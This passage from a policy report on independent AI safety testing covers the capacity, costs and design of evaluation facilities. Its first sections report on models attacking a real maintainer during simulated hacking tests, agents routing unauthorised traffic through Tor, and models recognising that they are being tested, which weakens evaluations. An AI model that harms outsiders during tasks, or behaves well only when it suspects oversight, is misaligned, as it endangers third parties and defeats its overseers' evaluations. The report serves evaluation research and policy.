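The institute's researchers then recreated the attack with a simulator that had no internet access. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real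 person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does, although it is much cheaper.

The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios, repeating each scenario two to five times.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back |
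|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
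| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected or met practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. That is more encouraging, but the model may also have worked out what the researchers were testing.

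### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of the runs checked for this. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. The problem has since grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

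This does not show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending to behave well. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and it might behave just as well if it suspected nothing. But the tester wants to know how the model acts when it thinks the consequences are real, and has very few runs that could show this. Suppose the model misbehaves in none of 300 runs but mentions that it might be in a test in 96% of them. That leaves only 12 runs with no stated suspicion. Twelve clean runs show with 95% confidence only that the misbehaviour rate is below about 22%, compared with 1% for the full 300. Those 12 might also be unusual in other ways, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing that down.

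Suspicion can also inflate the measured rate of attacks, because a model that thinks everything around it is fake may see no harm in attacking. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its score of 32% may be too high. However, in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real. Testers should give much less weight to good behaviour when the model suspects a test.

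Models seem to have these suspicions less often when doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models used inside the company showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time. This figure and the 96% come from different measures and different models, but the gap suggests that many tests still do not look much like ordinary work.

### What a safe test facility needs

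UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most testing about two months later, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), before resuming it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. The new checks include whether an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

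Live monitoring could have stopped the agents' unauthorised activity much sooner. It began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when general security software detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute then stopped every run within an hour. A facility should also give each run new accounts and keep agents from leaving messages for one another, unless the tester wants to study cooperation.

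Private test facilities have had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic first found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR. A facility therefore needs complete records, and somebody other than the test's designers should check that the connection is closed. A tester that finds such a mistake should also warn its other clients, because it may have used the same setup for them.

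Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but also easier for the model to recognise as a test. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 examined a website's security certificate to check whether it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An institute can copy public websites and fill them with invented people, but a convincing copy takes a lot of work, and models are getting better at spotting the flaws.

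### Useful findings and false comfort

Outside testing can be worth funding even if it doesn't prove that a model is safe. To find a vulnerability, a tester only has to show that an attack can succeed, which current methods do well. The UK government (2025) says UK AISI helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used, and OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5 and the ChatGPT agent are examples. Each repair is useful even if the testers missed other faults. It is hard to say how much harm the repairs have prevented, because when a fault is fixed before launch, nobody can observe the harm it would have caused.

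Testing also gives governments information that they would otherwise have to get from developers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of the institute's own results, so officials can follow how abilities change across companies. The July incident was also informative because it led the institute to measure the same behaviour in other models, though it would have been better to learn this without involving strangers.

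The case against outside tests is that people will treat them as guarantees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it clearly is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. Gyges finds the idea of METR as a check so implausible that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Cotra's doubts about the science are harder to answer, because more staff and legal powers would not remove them.

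Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic act. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's evidence inadequate, and nothing obliged it to improve that evidence. But they said so publicly even though Anthropic held a veto over the review, which is evidence against the idea that such testers only provide cover. The greater danger is that officials will read "we found no serious problem" as "there is no serious problem" and then relax other protections, such as monitoring or liability for harm. Higher AI Assurance Levels make it harder for a company to mislead its auditors, but they would not remove this danger, because the company itself may not know how its model will behave.

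Governments can reduce the risk of false comfort by giving good and bad results different legal effects. If a tester shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the law could require stronger safeguards or delay the release. A clean result would let the developer continue but would not protect it from lawsuits or excuse it from monitoring the model in use. Today's tests are good enough to support a rule like this, but not a certificate of safety or the July FRONTIER Act's comparison of a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. Developers would gain little by volunteering for tests that could only count against them, so the rule would need a legal duty to test.

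### Research on measurement

Developing better test methods is the kind of basic research that most deserves public money. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy website as its authors' own view, starts from the problem that test results often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Its five steps are broad, so the right-hand column below gives examples of research projects that each step might involve. These examples do not come from the roadmap.

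| Step in the roadmap | Research that a government could fund |
|---|---|
| Balance standard tests with local needs | More multilingual tests like the international network's joint exercises |
| Test throughout a system's life | Comparisons of test results with behaviour in use |
| Build a body of qualified examiners and report results clearly | Trials of how many known faults testers find, and of how officials understand their reports |
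| Fit tests to the technology and its users | Realistic but sealed environments for AI agents |
| Develop tests through an efficient, trusted process | Faster ways to update standards, with comments from several countries |

According to the roadmap, standard tests should lower costs for companies that work across borders. Standardising makes sense for a test that already works, such as one that checks whether a chatbot reveals private data. For tests of whether an agent would deceive its owner, governments should probably fund several competing methods before standardising any.

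Some of this research could estimate how much testers miss. Suppose two teams test the same model independently. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of the faults the first team missed, its 15 are half of the total, so the model has about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about five. Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of fault, so a government should choose teams with different methods. The method requires someone to pay for the same test twice, which developers seldom have a reason to do.

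Researchers could also measure how realistic a test is by mixing records of test tasks with records of real work, removing the names, and asking a model to sort them. If the model does no better than guessing, it probably can't recognise the test from the task alone. If it sorts 90% correctly, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves in real work. Better tools for reading the records would also help. UK AISI has released one, Transect, which it describes as a way for evaluators to follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

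Governments would probably learn the most from comparing tests with real use. A tester might predict from simulated exercises how often an agent will exceed its permissions, and then count how often it does so in a company's daily work. Measuring rare behaviour takes a great many records, which developers have. In its wider search for incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing. Using records of customers' work would raise serious privacy problems, so researchers could start with developers' internal use, where companies can get their employees' agreement more easily. A government could pay for the analysis, but companies would still have to give researchers access to their records.

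## How much testing capacity is needed and what it costs

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI, at a handful of non-profits and government bodies. Whether that is enough depends on how many models governments want tested and how thoroughly.

### The people and money available now

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (about $88 million). Some comparisons exaggerate its budget. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions £360 million of government money alongside the American centre's $10 million for one year, but the British figure must cover several years. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute without saying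 how long it would last. If spread over four years, it would raise the institute's yearly funding by almost half.

The non-profits are much smaller. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools large donations. AVERI, which campaigns for audits but does not carry them out, wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, and had raised $7.5 million by January, according to Fortune. Its target works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. The table uses that rate to estimate what METR and Apollo Research might cost to run.

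| Organisation | Staff | Yearly money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About $88 million, before the October increase |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan |
| METR | 21 to 50 | Perhaps $16 million, for 35 people |
| Apollo Research | 15 to 20 | Perhaps $8 million |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $6.5 million sought |

The staff figures for METR and Apollo are Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January, and both may have grown since.

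### Why reports on the American centre differ

According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI for 2026, including up to $10 million for the testing centre. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer reports that the loan covers two years, which brings the centre's total for 2026 to about $15 million.

ABC News puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money. The comparisons differ because only Transformer's includes the loan.

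The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, the amount in the draft Great American AI Act, but withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. A larger budget would achieve much less if the cap stayed low.

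The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. That is roughly $1 million a year per technical employee, a little more than UK AISI spends. Besides testing models, the centre would do safety research and warn the president directly about severe threats from AI.

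The centre would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than a developer uses for training. At $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, so most of the setup money would probably go on a building that could keep out foreign spies. The Federation wants this level of security because some tests require the model's weights and others use nuclear weapons data. If developers kept the weights on their own servers, the government could start with a cheaper facility, but it could not safely send its secret test questions to those servers.

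The Federation wanted the centre to be at full capacity by early 2027 and expected this to take more than 18 months. If Congress funded the plan now, the centre would not reach full capacity until mid-2028 at the earliest.

### What one evaluation costs

Most testing contracts are private, so published prices are scarce. Simple tests can cost almost nothing. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which studied whether emotional language sways models' decisions, sent 16,564 requests to eight mostly small or inexpensive models for $5.35. Agents cost more to test because each run takes many steps. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on the same tasks, reported in 2025 that 21,730 runs had cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The long tasks used to test the most capable models can cost far more per run.

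Human experts are usually the larger expense. METR has to pay skilled people to do its tasks to find out how long they take. For one collection of tasks published in 2025, 563 human attempts took more than 1,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost over $150,000, not including the cost of testing any models, although METR can reuse the results for later models.

Uplift studies need new participants each time. In a RAND study published in 2024, teams of three planned simulated biological attacks, with up to 80 hours per member. A dozen such teams would use up to 2,880 hours, or 72 working weeks. Using fewer people or a shorter exercise saves money but can make the result misleading. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of these trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and what they do.

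At AVERI's published rate, a specialist working 46 weeks a year costs about $10,000 a week. In a typical pre-release test, three specialists might spend five weeks testing a model for one risk, such as cyberattacks, using tests they already have. Their time would cost $150,000. Adding $50,000 for computing and $20,000 for 100 hours of advice from outside experts brings the estimate to $220,000. Testing for four risks would cost $880,000.

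Delays can easily make testing more expensive. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who change a model during the test, which invalidates earlier results, and who set usage limits so low that testers have to wait. Giving testers a stable version of the model and enough capacity would cost the developer little and save days of expensive work.

### How many testers governments would need

The table multiplies three assumed figures: the number of developers, the number of major releases each makes per year, and the work on each release.

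| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Person-weeks per release | 24 | 60 | 160 |
| Total person-weeks each year | 480 | 2,880 | 14,400 |
| Full-time testers needed | 21 | 125 | 626 |
| Yearly cost | $14 million | $71 million | $340 million |

In the low case, two people spend four weeks on each of three risks. In the middle case, three people spend five weeks on each of four risks. In the high case, a second team repeats all of that work, and auditors spend another 40 person-weeks on the company's records, staff and safeguards.

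Testers also have to design new tests, repair software and write reports, so the table assumes that they spend only half of their 46 working weeks testing particular models. The cost includes their full salaries and overheads, plus $70,000 for computing and outside experts each time a team tests a model for one risk. It leaves out uplift studies and secure buildings.

If "a few hundred" specialists means 300, the low case would occupy 7% of them and the middle case about 42%. The high case would need twice as many specialists as exist. This fits Brundage and colleagues' view that testers could probably give most frontier developers a basic audit, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most thorough kind. The middle case would still be a strain, because many of the 300 work on research or policy and could not simply switch to testing.

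By this estimate, CAISSI's current budget would just about pay for the low case if CAISSI did nothing else. The $100 million in the draft bill would cover the middle case, but the $20 million that the committee approved would fall far short of that.

Testers would also need more people in busy periods than the yearly averages show. In the middle case, they would need about 55 people testing models in an average week, but 96 at once if all eight developers released a model in the same month. Releases do sometimes cluster. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, both appeared in September 2026. Testers would need spare staff for such months or would have to cut some tests short.

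Embedded evaluators would add to this demand. Apollo agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, which would have taken up at least 30% of Apollo's January staff. Keeping six people at each of five developers all year would require 30 testers. Laws like the SAFE AI Act, which would require tests before a company uses a model internally, could also add many tests of models that the company never releases.

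### What money cannot fix quickly

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. The New York Times reports that many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Paying 100 specialists $2 million each would cost more than twice the institute's yearly budget, so, like the proposed national AI laboratory, it has to attract people with the work itself.

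Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits even more than the lower salary. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 people were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Few engineers can afford to give up such gains, so a government that wants to hire from developers may have to let some recruits keep their shares but exclude them from work on that company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for auditors, in which specialists could help with an audit if they disclosed their shares, but could not lead it.

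Some of the institute's staff see their work as a temporary "tour of duty". If specialists stayed for two years on average, an institute with 100 of them would have to replace 50 a year to stay the same size. Testers who need secret information also have to wait for security clearance, which often takes months. The United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens, which excludes many AI researchers who work there.

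Retraining people who already have most of the skills is quicker than training new researchers. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for academics, including graduate students who could use the income. Brundage told Fortune that teams could combine financial auditors, cybersecurity testers, AI safety specialists and academics. This seems the best way to add testing capacity in the next year or two, since cybersecurity firms already have many people who test companies' defences. But each team still needs someone who understands how a frontier model might hide an ability or cheat on a test.

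Expanding testing capacity too fast can lower its quality. When a team doubles in a year, half its members are new, and the experienced half spend much of their time training them. If a law also requires more audits than competent firms can supply, careless firms will fill the gap. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend reporting at least quarterly on the amount and quality of testing capacity, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A government could use such reports to phase in its requirements, starting with the developers whose models seem most dangerous.

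Governments can also lose testing capacity when they reorganise. In July 2026, Britain's new government decided to break up the department that housed UK AISI. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the change to take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". He asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum.

### How far automation changes the sum

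Automated tests can run at large scale with little human oversight, and testers already use them for some of their work. When four UK AISI staff tried to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax, they used a program that sent it thousands of prompts until it complied. Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditing to rely heavily on automation because it has to grow much faster than financial auditing did.

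Suppose that, of the 60 person-weeks per release in the middle case, testers spend 30 running tests and reading the records, and the other 30 choosing tests, judging results, dealing with the developer and writing the report. If software did 90% of the running and reading, the total would fall to 33 person-weeks. If the rest of the testers' work shrank in proportion, governments would need about 69 testers instead of 125. They would still need more than 60 if software did all of the running and reading.

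The remaining work is hard to automate safely. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR treated cheating, and a faster program would not have settled that. Testers can use an AI model to read transcripts, but they need to check its judgements, especially if the company under test made that model. Automation also doesn't replace the participants in an uplift study.

More capable models also make tests more expensive. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Paying five experts $100 an hour to each complete it once, as a baseline for comparison, would cost about $10,000. Once models can do that task easily, testers need a harder one. If the new task takes a person 200 hours, the same baseline would cost $100,000.

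Agreed standards could also save time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what good performance means. For ordinary products such as customer-service chatbots, a published standard would let testers skip much of this work and build software they could reuse for many clients. It would help less with a newly released frontier model, because testers may not yet know what to look for.

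### Developers' budgets and drug reviews

All these sums are small next to what the developers spend. If eight companies each only just met the July FRONTIER Act's top-tier threshold of $10 billion in spending over three years, they would together spend about $27 billion a year. The middle case would cost less than 0.3% of that. The largest companies spend far more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $91 billion in capital investments in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. At that rate, it spent the equivalent of UK AISI's yearly budget in less than nine hours. A modest levy on developers could pay for the middle case.

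In the middle case, testing an AI release costs about $1.5 million, roughly a third of the $4.3 million fee the FDA charges for a typical new drug. If governments charged developers the FDA's fee for each of the 48 releases, they would raise about $206 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's current budget. Drug reviews also take much longer than AI testing. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug application within ten months of accepting it for review.

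Most model releases are a smaller change than a new drug, so some could be tested more cheaply and quickly. But the FDA's fee mainly pays officials to examine evidence the company has already gathered in years of clinical trials. AI testers often have to produce much of the evidence themselves, in a few weeks and without agreed standards for how much is enough. Charging developers of the most capable models as much as drug companies pay would be reasonable, but governments would need several years to train enough testers to use the money well.
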